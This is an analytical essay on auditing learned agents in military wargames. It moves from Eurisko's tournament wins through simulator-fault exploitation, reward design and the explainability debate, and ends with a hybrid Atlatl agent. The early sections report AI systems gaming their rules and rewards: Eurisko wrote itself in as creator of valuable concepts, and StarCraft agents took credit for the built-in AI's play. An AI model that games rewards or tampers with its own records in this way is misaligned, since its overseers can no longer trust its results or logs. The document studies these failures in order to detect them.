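A result can be repeatable and still depend on a loophole. The classic case is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Players designed fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and then fought each other. According to *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

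Eurisko, which was not a neural network, changed a fleet design, simulated a battle against the previous design, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules of thumb that guided the next change. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The tournament's designers, who had modelled the game mathematically, also thought about 20 such ships was best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5, but after five exchanges the enemy had none left. Several opponents resigned almost at once.

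Some of the design worked only because of how the rules were written. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and carried 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship at full strength. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. If Eurisko had been losing, that ship could have held the front line alone while the rest withdrew for repairs, and the battle would have effectively started again.

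The organisers banned repairs for 1982 and changed other rules. Eurisko produced a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. Fixing the loopholes one agent has found does not make a simulator safe to use with the next agent.

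Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had mostly found unrealistic loopholes, with perhaps little application to real naval design. This did not matter to him because he wanted to win the tournament, but it would matter a great deal to a navy. Eurisko is also a warning about relying on interpretability. Its rules of thumb were readable and Lenat could correctly explain why the fleet won, but his explanation was about the game's rules rather than real naval combat.

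Eurisko would have been difficult to audit for other reasons. After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat went through its output, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the first win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program, but an outsider would need a log of his edits to check that split. The source code was also unavailable to the public for about 40 years. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* describes how enthusiasts found it in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death, and reports that one of them has since run it with almost no changes. Reproducing the 1981 fleet would also require the program's saved state and a record of Lenat's interventions.

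Eurisko corrupted its own records, which included a field naming the creator of each concept. Lenat noticed that the value of one rule kept rising, and Johnson relates that the rule did nothing except find the most valuable new concepts and put its own name in the creator field. Developers can prevent this by keeping the audit log somewhere the agent cannot write to.

Newer agents find the same sort of loophole. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a US Army-sponsored project that trained agents to command a brigade's attack across a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points. In early experiments, an agent exploited a fault in the simulator to send armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The researchers warn that people often miss such faults during training and find them only by inspecting the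 trained agent's behaviour. They also regard this as a use for learned agents, since it shows developers which faults to repair in the simulator.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, from work done in 2019, agents in StarCraft II left the area in which they controlled their units, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Anyone judging the agents by their score would have credited them with the built-in AI's tactics.

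The reward function can be at fault even when the simulator is accurate. An auditor can learn a lot by working out which behavior it rewards. In the StarCraft II version of the Army scenario, Blue gained 10 points for crossing the wadi and lost 10 for retreating. Without that penalty, an agent could have earned points by driving back and forth. Blue also gained 10 points for each Red unit it destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed. Losing two units to destroy three therefore brought a net gain of 10 points, even though a commander might have considered the trade unacceptable.

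The researchers also ran the scenario in OpSim, a military simulator, with a different reward. It deducted 1 point for each friendly unit lost and, at every step, 0.01 points for each kilometre left to the goal. The agent therefore lost as many points by waiting ten steps 10 kilometres from the goal as by losing a unit. After about 212,000 simulated battles, the learned commander lost 0.4 Blue units on average and destroyed 8.4 Red units, while a commander following rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The learned commander achieved this by fighting only with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and keeping vulnerable units out of contact. The casualty results are good, but an auditor would also want to know how often each commander reached the objective.

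For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, advises developers to log measures of the real task separately from the training reward. If the reward rises but those measures do not, the agent has probably found a loophole. The guide also suggests checking whether a scripted player can reproduce a move that looks impossible. In the Army case, a one-line script ordering a tank across the wadi at the wrong place would have been enough, because if the tank crossed, the fault was in the simulator.

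For the northern road, the auditor could watch a sample of Red's wins on a map and write a short script that copies the main manoeuvre. If the script wins only because Red's trucks can cross a marsh, the developers should make the marsh impassable and run the same agent again. If its win rate then falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the original claim has failed. The developers would still have to retrain the agent on the corrected map to estimate Red's chances fairly, because it learned its tactics when the marsh was passable. Testing in a second simulator, preferably built by another team, is a further check, since two teams are less likely to have made the same mistake.

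### Is the result evidence about war?

Even a repeatable win in an accurate simulator may reveal little about how people would fight. Panda and Reddie make this objection to games between language models. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure, so its data are about people, including their professional habits, attitudes to risk and behaviour in a team. On this view, treating a wargame as a search for the best strategy is a category error. Games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. The same reasoning applies to a network that learned by playing itself.

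The objection is sound when the claim is about what people would choose. For example, games between software agents cannot by themselves establish that Red's commander would take the northern road, however many are played. The same objection applies to using the escalation results in nuclear games to predict what a president would do.

The best reply is that not every question in a wargame is about human choice. Major General Grierson's game of 1905 exposed a shortage of ships, which would have been just as real if a computer had found it. Similarly, if an agent's result suggests that Red's vehicles can travel the northern road in four hours and Blue's reserve needs six to block it, the auditor can check those times with a map and a stopwatch. Panda and Reddie are writing mainly about nuclear crises, which depend much more on decisions than on travel times.

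This reply supports the claim that Red could win by the northern road, but not the figure of 90 per cent. That figure depends on how Blue behaves, and in the example a script plays Blue. A human Blue might notice the first trucks and blow up a bridge. The analyst could fairly report that the agent found a route that beat this version of Blue in 180 of 200 games, and that planners should look at the timings.

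A second reply is that staffs may use language models in a real crisis, so analysts would also need to study the models' behaviour. Panda and Reddie do not rule this out. They say only that, as of 2026, human-controlled conflict still seems the most likely form of nuclear war. Analysts would have to get their evidence from the same models, with the same instructions, that the staffs would use.

Researchers can also test how closely an agent resembles a human adversary. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) used a NATO Arctic crisis game to ask whether an AI-powered adversary could behave realistically and coherently. For a border incident, researchers could have human experts play the same positions and compare their choices with the agent's. For nuclear war, there are no real cases to compare with, and matching human players would show only that the agent behaves like people who know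 they are in a game.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Armed forces already have a procedure for deciding whether to rely on a simulation. Verification checks that the software does what its designers specified. Validation checks that the model represents the real world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for that use. A model of tank movement might pass all three for planning road marches and still be unfit for studying river crossings.

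The UK MoD defines "validation" slightly differently for AI, as meeting the user's needs. A learned Red agent that gives trainees a hard game may meet an instructor's needs without resembling any real enemy, so an analyst who hears that an agent is "validated" should ask what purpose it was validated for.

Learned agents are harder to verify because nobody can trace a requirement, such as "Red should protect its supply line", to a particular line of code. The UK MoD acknowledges that AI developers often lose this traceability at the most detailed level of requirements, and asks them to show instead that the training algorithm and data together meet the intent of the requirements. In this example, developers would need to run many test games in which Blue threatens Red's supply line.

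Learned agents also test the simulator harder than human players do, because they try moves its designers never expected people to make. The developers may have to validate the simulator again before an agent trains in it, focusing mostly on unusual cases that nobody checked before.

Retraining causes a further problem because each new set of weights is in effect a new model. The UK MoD requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because a network can lose one ability while learning another. An organisation that retrains its Red agent every week would need either largely automated tests or a rule that analysts use only the latest version that has passed.

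*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) shows how thoroughly researchers can validate a simulation that contains language models. It simulates the institutions around AI testing, such as funders, regulators and the media, rather than war. The researchers checked whether the simulated incentives looked realistic, subjected the simulation to a sudden shock, removed incidents to see what changed, and compared runs with different language models and with simple rules in place of the models. A wargame analyst could copy all of these checks, but most of them test whether a finding holds when the simulation changes, which is easier to establish than whether the finding matches the world.

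### What official rules require

The UK MoD's directive is the most specific of the public rules for this purpose. The systems it covers include software for developing courses of action and reinforcement learning used in command and control, so it clearly applies to a learned agent that recommends plans. It does not name wargame opponents, so whether it applies to a practice opponent is a matter of judgement. Staff must apply the directive at every stage, including early research, but where compliance is impossible they may tailor it if they assess the extra risk.

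Several of its requirements correspond to items in the list of records. Teams must record where training data came from and keep all data that influence the agent's output under configuration management, which means controlling and recording every version. Every model must come with a statement of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Testing must cover the full range of conditions the team intends the system for, including the edges, and must show that the system behaves safely outside that range. Anyone who uses AI to produce a document must declare it, so a staff paper containing an agent's plan should carry a label.

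The directive also recommends, but does not require, that developers document and justify the measures they used to optimise the system, which would include a reward function. When a system gives advice, the team should identify alternative sources of information, and an expert should make additional checks on the output for important or risky decisions. The directive has no explicit rule about keeping random seeds or complete game logs, so a team could comply with it and still be unable to replay a game.

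The Pentagon has long required its models and simulations to be verified, validated and accredited under Instruction 5000.61. Its AI principles, adopted in 2020, also call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An auditor can take a procedure from the instruction and a goal from the principles, but neither was written as a checklist for learned agents in wargames.

NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and the UK MoD reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre ran its Rasputitsa experiment in 2025 partly to establish what conditions AI should meet before the centre uses it in training and planning, which suggests that the centre did not yet have settled rules of its own. China has standards for "intelligent wargaming", according to a listing in Wargaming Weekly, but the listing does not show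 whether they require analysts to keep an agent's seeds, reward function or training scenarios.

### Reviewing the game afterwards

Armies have a routine for examining records, the after-action review, in which participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why, and what to do differently. Reviewers cannot debrief a learned agent as they would a human player, so they have to work out why it made its moves from the moves themselves and any explanations the software provides.

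Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the after-action review for AI agents and called it AAR/AI. Reviewers state what they think the agent should do before they see its move, then compare the move with their expectation and try to explain any difference. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the procedure on people who knew the kind of strategy game the agent was playing. Those who followed it were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not, and they also located faults more precisely. This is strong evidence for a procedure that requires little more than time. The test used a simplified game, though, and a staff officer reviewing a three-day campaign would have to choose which of several thousand moves to examine.

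The US Naval War College tried a different safeguard in Global 21, a 2026 game for the Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Analysts loaded the game's data into MAGE, an AI system that helped identify findings relevant to the research questions. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) reports that the college kept these findings separate from the analysts' own and then compared the two sets.

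Keeping the analyst's findings separate from the machine's is a simple protection against automation bias. An analyst who reads the machine's list first may stop looking for what it missed, and any later agreement between the two would mean little. Compton and colleagues do not report how many findings matched. They conclude that, overall, the AI tools were better at describing the game than at judging what mattered in it. The tools could summarize individual files accurately but still fail to piece together what had happened across the whole game.

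They attribute part of the trouble to the records. Umpires describing the same engagement might identify a ship by its hull number, an abbreviation or its name, and the evidence for a single decision was spread across a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. Experienced analysts could connect these records because they knew the scenario and the people who wrote the notes. Analysts also had to work out who had made each decision, because commanders gave the main orders but a separate "Battle Watch" made tactical choices on their behalf while the simulation ran.

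Compton and colleagues recommend one identifier for each unit, a time-stamped entry linking the player's reasons for each decision to the adjudicated outcome, and a note of who recorded each observation and in what role. Analysts could then trace a machine-generated finding back to its evidence. A learned Red agent's moves would fit into the same record, with the agent's version in place of the player's name. The reasons would be harder to record, because a reinforcement learning agent produces none and a language model may produce false ones.

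## Whether an analyst needs an explanation

An analyst can have a complete log of what an agent did and still be unable to explain why. Some people think this should rule the agent out for serious work. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Applied to wargames, the argument against relying on opaque agents has four steps:

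1. An analyst must be able to defend any recommendation they rely on.
2. Defending a recommendation requires the reasons behind it.
3. A learned agent supplies no reasons that anyone can check.
4. So an analyst should not rely on a learned agent's recommendation.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

Several researchers have raised the concerns behind these premises. *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming* (Knack and Powell, 2023), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, lists over-trust and the difficulty of establishing causality among the technical challenges, and accountability among the policy challenges. Knack and Powell also call for research into how wargames produce knowledge, so that AI tools do not make the findings less certain. Black and Darken (2024) report in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence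 for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* that the study classed generating courses of action as a high-risk, high-reward use. They regard winning games as only a first step towards giving planners useful insight.

Davis and Bracken (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* that AI should help players understand how an adversary might see the situation, what it might be calculating, and where it might be mistaken. An agent that outputs only moves does not do this, even if it wins.

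### How much there is to defend

It is hard to deny that an analyst who tells a commander to adopt a plan must be able to defend it. People may die carrying the plan out, and "the program chose it" would not satisfy the commander or a later inquiry. But analysts also make weaker claims. Here are three statements about the same plan:

- The staff should spend an afternoon on this plan.
- This plan beat a scripted Red in 180 of 200 simulated games.
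- Blue should carry out this plan.

An analyst needs little justification for suggesting that the staff look at a plan, because a mistake wastes only an afternoon. The claim about 200 games needs records that an auditor can check, but the agent's reasons would add nothing to it. Goodman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lucky missile might sink Blue's only aircraft carrier early on in 2 to 5 per cent of games. A planner would want to know about that risk even if nobody could explain the agent's other moves. Analysts most need to give reasons when they advise Blue to act.

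### Defending a plan on its merits

The premise critics dispute most is that an analyst needs the reasons behind a recommendation to defend it. In their review for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Goodman and colleagues call explainability "desirable rather than essential". They think watching simulated games and analysing the network's activity can partly explain an agent's decisions.

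The best argument that an analyst doesn't need an explanation of the agent's choice is that the reasons for a plan are distinct from the agent's reasons for choosing it. Suppose an agent recommends that Blue's tanks cross a river at a ford instead of the bridge. The analyst finds that the ford is 80 centimetres deep in August, that the tanks can wade through 1.2 metres, and that Red's guns cover the bridge but cannot reach the ford. These are good reasons to use the ford. They may have had nothing to do with the agent's choice, but the commander can check each of them and ask what happens if it rains.

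The analyst should be careful about adding the agent's win rate to the case for crossing at the ford. The plan might have won 90 per cent of its simulated games because the simulator let supply trucks drive through a marsh, in which case the wins would not support the choice of crossing. To test whether the ford's safety from Red's guns mattered, the analyst could extend the guns' range in the simulator until they cover the ford, and play the plan again. If the win rate hardly changes, that safety was probably not the reason the plan won.

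A defence on the merits also works only if people can see the merits. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that commanders will find an AI system's strategy harder to understand the more creative it is. It compares such strategies to Ulysses S. Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in 1863 by marching deep into enemy territory without a supply line. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. A staff that accepted only plans it could justify by normal standards would have rejected Grant's.

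Vicksburg is a favourable example, because reckless-looking plans that failed as expected are less likely to be remembered. Sherman also knew Grant and had reasons to trust him apart from the plan. Hill and Blair acknowledge this and think commanders could come to trust AI similarly, through its results.

### Defending a plan on the agent's record

Hill and Blair base their proposal on the field artillery, which fires only when independent calculations of the firing data agree within a tolerance. They would give the same problem to several AI systems built by different teams. The systems' recommendation would go to the commander if they agreed, and a person would investigate if they didn't. Nobody would need to know how any system reached its answer.

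Agreement among several agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer a question with two options correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree in 52 per cent of cases, and the answer they agree on is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all trained in the same simulator, and a fault in it misleads all three in one scenario in ten. In the other scenarios their errors are still independent, and each agent is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. But when all three agree, they are now right only 86 per cent of the time, so the agreed answer is about nine times as likely to be wrong. Language models from different companies may also share mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text.

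Artillery crews can also correct their next shot by watching where the last one lands, but war planners have no such check, so several agents could keep agreeing on the same mistake.

An analyst could instead rely on a single agent's past performance, but would need to know which past games are relevant. In 2020, Goodman and colleagues considered agents trained by deep reinforcement learning unsuitable for completely unseen scenarios, and expected any substantial change to require more training. If a bridge is now down, for example, the agent's record may still be a good guide, provided the agent never used the bridge. The analyst therefore needs to know something about why the agent won before using its record to defend a new plan.

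Wood would rely on familiarity instead of explanations. He argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and fix AI systems. A soldier in combat has no time to read a full explanation, and a short one may leave out what matters or mislead. One image classifier highlighted almost the same parts of a picture of a dog as evidence of a Siberian husky and as evidence of a flute. Wood compares an opaque system to an assault dog, whose handler cannot know its reasons but can predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist could. He says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but that describing them to a stranger would probably not help much.

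Wood is writing about weapons in combat, whereas a wargame analyst usually has days to examine a recommendation and is looking for faults before anyone acts on it. That is much closer to the design and repair work in which Wood thinks explanations are valuable. Familiarity is also hard to pass on. A dog handler can call the dog back because something seems wrong, but an analyst who has watched an agent play a thousand games still has to persuade a commander who has seen none of them. And if the developers retrain the agent every month, the analyst has to become familiar with it again each time.

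Wood's warning that explainability could become a box to tick applies to wargames. An organisation might buy an agent because it comes with an explanation screen, then give it to analysts who have never studied how it fails.

### What a recommendation depends on

Goodman and colleagues also describe a case in which they would ideally want an explanation. An agent attacks a ship in a wargame whose results will inform decisions about what forces to build. They would like to know whether the agent attacked because it believed the ship carried a particular weapon, and whether it would have acted differently without that belief.

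If the agent's choice to attack depended on the ship's weapon, that choice is only as sound as the intelligence about the weapon, and the staff should reconsider it if they receive a new report that the ship is unarmed. The analyst can often find out whether it did by removing the weapon from the scenario and running the agent again, without understanding the network's calculations.

A weaker form of the premise therefore holds. To defend a plan, an analyst needs to know which assumptions it depends on and whether they are sound. That is still demanding. For example, a plan may work only if Red commits its reserve early, because every Red in training did so. The analyst would have to try the plan against Reds that hold their reserve back and judge which Red the real enemy is likely to resemble.

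Different people need different explanations. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a computing system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks the knowledge to explain what it does. A commander may only need to know which intelligence report would change the agent's recommendation, so the agent could be opaque to its developer and still clear enough for the commander's purpose.

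### Human players have hidden reasons too

Experiments like the one with the ship can test whether a proposed reason affected the agent's decision, and a few explanation methods show part of the agent's actual calculation. The premise that a learned agent supplies no reasons anyone can check is therefore too strong. But these methods have limits, and asking the agent to explain itself is not a reliable substitute.

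Asking people works better, though how much better is open to dispute. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes a human umpire's reasoning as "transparent, debatable, and adjustable" and contrasts it with a computer model's ruling, which people often accept without question although its assumptions may be deep in the code.

Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, are less confident about human players. They point out that analysts can only infer players' thinking from their decisions, and that two players can make the same decision for different reasons. Checking for consistency does not solve the problem, because the same player may think differently the next time. A rule that excluded learned agents because their reasons are hidden would also exclude human players.

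An analyst can at least question human players after a game. If an officer says she held back her reserve because she expected a landing in the south, the analyst can check whether she had received a report of one, ask what would have changed her mind, and see whether her teammates remember her reasoning the same way. Her account may still be wrong. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential, and suggest using language models to find moments where players' stated reasons did not match their decisions.

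The analyst cannot ask a reinforcement learning agent for its reasons, but can rerun its decision without the report of a landing to see whether the decision changes. The analyst cannot run the same test on the officer because she remembers the first game. With a language model, the analyst can do both, but should give more weight to the rerun than to the model's stated reasons.

The analyst also has to think of the right reason to test, which is harder with a machine. Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND argue in *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, 2025) that people are naturally good at reading other people but often misinterpret machines. An analyst who shares an officer's training can make a good guess about why she held back, but may be far off when guessing why a network did.

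### RAND's readable agents

In the 1980s, RAND combined rule-based models with a conventional simulation to study military strategy as a game. People had written the rules, so an analyst could read them. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (Davis, 1988) discusses a different problem RAND faced, which was how to represent knowledge in a field with no acknowledged body of experts and no experimental data.

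An invented example is the rule "If Blue uses one nuclear weapon and Red is still advancing, Red continues with conventional forces." A reader could find this rule and confirm that the program had followed it. But nobody could say with much confidence whether Soviet leaders would have done the same, because no comparable war had taken place.

An analyst can check whether an agent acted for the reasons given and whether those reasons are good. If the agent follows a readable rule, the analyst can see why it acted but may be unable to judge whether the rule is sound. If an opaque learned agent recommends crossing a river at a ford, the analyst may never learn why it chose the ford, but can check the recommendation by measuring the ford's depth. An opaque agent's recommendation on a well-understood question may therefore be easier to defend than a readable agent's recommendation on a question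 nobody understands.

Worman and Rooney reach a similar conclusion from their experience running games. They consider AI relatively sound for familiar topics, where analysts can cross-check the results by other means. Unfamiliar topics carry greater risks even without AI, and AI adds to them.

Readable rules still have an advantage because people can edit them individually. An officer who thinks Red would stop advancing after a nuclear strike can change the rule and run the game again. If Blue's plan succeeds under one rule and fails under the other, the commander learns that the plan depends on a disputed belief about Red. A trained network has no such rule to edit. The developers could change the reward function and retrain it, but other behaviour might change too.

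Varying the rules is especially useful when nobody knows which rule is right. Davis and Bracken also write about an adversary's *possible* perceptions and calculations. An analyst who cannot establish how Red thinks can still show a commander how a plan performs against several plausible versions of Red.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The four-step argument is strongest when an agent recommends a plan. An analyst who knows what the plan depends on, and can check those assumptions independently of the agent, can defend the plan, and it then hardly matters that the idea came from software. If the analyst cannot do both, the argument holds and the plan should not be recommended, even if it has a high win rate.

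The need for an explanation is nearly as strong when an agent stands in for a real adversary, because the analyst is then claiming that Red *would* make a move, not just that it *could*. If nobody can connect the move to a plausible motive, it gives little support for that claim.

The argument for explanations is weak when the agent is a practice opponent, because an instructor has to defend only the lessons that players take away, not the opponent's moves. Compton and colleagues worry that players will focus on how to "beat the machine" and learn the wrong things about a real enemy. This concern is serious, but explaining the machine's moves would not remove it and could help players exploit the machine.

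The argument for requiring an explanation is weakest when the agent only suggests ideas. Goodman and colleagues consider AI particularly suitable for wargames that develop new concepts, because the purpose of these games is to explore. The agent does not have to follow existing doctrine, and developers can use training methods that look for many different strategies instead of the single best one. The staff can watch the games and judge for themselves whether a strategy makes sense.

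Explanations could still save time. If one suggestion in 20 is good and the staff need half a day to test each, finding a good one takes ten working days on average. Explanations that let them discard half of the bad suggestions at a glance would cut that to a little over five days. These explanations would not have to meet the standard for briefing a commander.

### Whether machines should play at all

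Some critics would object to a machine player even if it could explain every move perfectly. Panda and Reddie object because they see wargames as a way to study human judgement. Compton and colleagues similarly value wargames for what people do when a carrier sinks or a plan fails, and for the players' conversations. They would use models to prepare tables of likely combat results, to work out which sensors can detect which units, and to sort through notes after the game.

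Ellison and Shepherd regard a wargame as a thought experiment in which players build a mental model of the conflict and act on it. They conclude that AI can only have a supporting role as long as the main aim is to assess and improve human decision-making. This conclusion is true almost by definition, and their paper does not cover replacing players with machines.

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as an expert does. In these games, players propose actions and argue about whether they would succeed. Cohen argues that a model has no grudge against the facilitator, has no favourites among the other players, does not forget things as people do, and draws on more information than any official could. She also doubts that it would keep a secret, and she thinks it looks for the best output, whereas people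 treat a wargame as a matter of survival.

Some of these differences look easier to reduce than others. A designer could give the model only the documents that an official in that position would have read, and researchers could test how well it keeps secrets. Realistic grudges and forgetfulness would be harder to produce. The contrast over survival is doubtful, because human players do not always treat the game as real either. Goodman and colleagues describe players who gamble everything on the last turn because the game will end before the enemy can punish them. But they add that AI agents are particularly prone to this unless their developers specify the reward carefully.

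Worman and Rooney have a narrower objection. Each side in a wargame acts on its own picture of the other, which is often wrong even when both sides are human. Replacing one side with a machine adds another source of error, so the analyst may learn more about how people deal with machines than about the conflict.

Supporters of AI in wargames point out that current methods also have faults. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls today's wargaming costly and opaque, and argues that wider access to AI tools would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. CIA's *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a trial that paired six human players with AI agents, each with a set temperament. The team reported promising preliminary findings about how conversational AI could complement intelligence officers' work. A trial this small is early evidence, and it concerns agents working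 with people, which is easier to reconcile with the critics' views than agents replacing people.

The objections are most convincing when a game is meant to find out what people would decide, and matter less when it is meant to find out whether tanks can use a ford. Even then, a commander who hears that "a wargame found" something may assume that experienced officers argued about it for several days, so the analyst should say in the briefing if software made the decisions.

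## A learned commander directing scripted units

A hybrid agent is a player that makes some decisions with learned parts and others with scripted parts, which can reduce the number of decisions that nobody can explain. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) used a trained network to decide where groups of units should go and written rules to decide how each unit moves and fights. Black had already set out the design in his Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), which also includes related experiments that the later paper leaves out.

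*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes a long-term goal of building a superhuman agent that could advise military planners. Black is a Marine Corps officer who advises the service's wargaming division on AI. It is therefore fair to judge the hybrid agent on whether an analyst could defend its choices, as well as on how often it wins.

### Atlatl

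Black and Darken tested the agent in Atlatl, a combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School built for quick experiments with AI. Units stand on a board of hexagons, and the two sides move in alternating phases. Black's experiments use only infantry, which in each phase can move one hexagon or attack an enemy in a neighbouring hexagon. The combat model is deliberately simple. Black and Darken describe it as deterministic, meaning that the same attack in the same circumstances always does the same damage.

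Atlatl calculates the score from Blue's side. Blue gains a point for each point of damage to Red and loses one for each point of damage to its own units. Every unit starts with 100 strength points. When a unit falls below 50, Atlatl removes it and awards its remaining points to the other side, so destroying a unit always changes the score by 100 points in total. The side that holds a city earns 24 points per phase if the board has one city, or 12 per city if it has two. A side takes a city by moving a unit into it and keeps it until an enemy unit enters, even if its own unit has left.

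Holding the only city for just over four phases therefore earns as many points as destroying a unit. Holding it for all 40 phases of a game would earn 960 points, more than destroying an army of nine units. An agent that heads straight for the cities will tend to do well in Atlatl, whether or not that would be good generalship.

### How the agent divides the work

The scripted part is a short set of rules called Pass-Agg. For each unit, it works like this:

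1. Compare the total strength of the two sides. If the unit's own side is at least as strong, its posture is offensive. Otherwise it is defensive.
2. If an enemy is in a neighbouring hexagon, attack it. If there are several, pick one at random.
3. If not, give each hexagon within reach a score and move to the lowest, which may mean staying put. In an offensive posture, the score is the distance to the nearest enemy plus the distance to the nearest city. In a defensive posture, it is only the distance to the nearest city.

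Black and Darken call the script's responses deterministic, which is true of its movement but not of its choice of target.

The learned part, called a manager, has no piece on the board. Each manager commands three units, so a side with nine units has three managers. A manager chooses one of 49 areas and assigns it to all three of its units. An area is a central hexagon and the two rings around it, a total of 19 hexagons if the whole area fits on the board.

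To make the choice, a network receives the 10 × 10 board reduced to a 7 × 7 grid with 17 layers of information, or 833 numbers. The layers include the units' positions and strength, the terrain, the owners of the cities, the areas that other managers have chosen, the phase and the current score. The network estimates the future reward, or Q-value, for each of the 49 areas and selects the area with the highest value.

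Units outside the chosen area move towards it but stop to attack any adjacent enemy. Units inside it follow Pass-Agg using only information from within the area, except that they can also attack an adjacent enemy outside it.

The manager can choose again as soon as all its surviving units are inside the area, but not before, and it may pick the same area. If one of them stops to fight on the way, the manager cannot choose again until that unit arrives or Atlatl removes it.

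The manager's reward in training differs from the game score:

reward = max(*R* − *P*, 0) × (current strength ÷ original strength) + end bonus

*R* is the number of points the manager's units earned while carrying out its last choice. *P* is a penalty of 25 for choosing the same area as another manager, and the bonus is 25 points when the game ends. Suppose a manager's units gain 120 points and have 225 of their original 300 strength points left. The reward is 120 × 0.75 = 90. If they lose points instead, the reward is zero, whether they lose 10 or 200. Heavy losses reduce later rewards through the strength ratio, but the manager still has less reason to avoid a disaster than it would if its reward were the game score.

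### Options

In reinforcement learning, an order such as "go to this area" is an option, a way of behaving that lasts for several steps but counts as one choice. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. An option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a condition that ends it. In the hybrid agent, the scripts are the policy, and the option ends when all surviving units have arrived.

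Options make learning easier because the agent has fewer values to learn. Black illustrates this with a building of four identical rooms, each with 25 squares, where an agent must find the exit. An agent that learns single steps needs a value for each of four moves in each of 100 squares, or 400 values. With options, it can learn how to leave any room by the north door or the west door, which takes 2 × 25 × 4 = 200 values. It then needs only 8 more to learn which door to use in each of the four rooms.

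The saving on a battlefield can be much larger. A unit in Atlatl has up to seven choices per phase: six neighbouring hexagons, or doing nothing. If it acts at random, as learning agents mostly do at first, its chance of following one particular six-step route to a city is 1 in 7^6, or 1 in 117,649. Many routes lead to the same city, so the odds of reaching it are better than that, but three units seldom arrive together by chance. A manager choosing at random sends all three to a given area one time in 49.

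Because options last for different lengths of time, the agent has to take their duration into account when it compares them. Black gives the value of choosing *a* in state *s* as:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ^τ V(*s*′)]

Here *R* is the reward from carrying out the choice, τ is the number of steps it takes, and V(*s*′) is the value of the situation at the end. E is the average over the possible outcomes. If γ is 0.93, a good position six steps away counts for about 65 per cent of its value, so a nearer but slightly worse position may be the better choice.

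This design limits the agent to what its options allow. A manager cannot order one unit to hold a city while the other two go around the flank, because it assigns all three the same area. It also cannot withdraw a unit that has an enemy beside it, because the scripts always attack. If the best plan requires either of these, the agent cannot learn it, however long it trains.

### The scores

Each game took place on a 10 × 10 board with one or two cities and 6 or 9 units per side. If one side had fewer units, the cities were on its side of the board. Black and Darken compared the hybrid with two other Blue players: Pass-Agg on its own, and a fully learned agent whose network chose every unit's move. Red always used Pass-Agg. Training lasted 10 million steps. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds, and each Blue player played 100,000 evaluation games per seed.

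| Seed | Script | Fully learned | Hybrid | Hybrid's lead over script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 | 712 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 | 735 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 | 418 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 | 131 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 | 230 |
| Reported mean | −1 | −603 | 490 | 491 |

The hybrid scored highest with every seed. Its average score of 490 is about what a side would earn by holding the only city for half the game. The script's reported mean of −1 must be wrong, because its five scores average 45. With that correction, the hybrid leads the script by an average of 445 points, which is still large.

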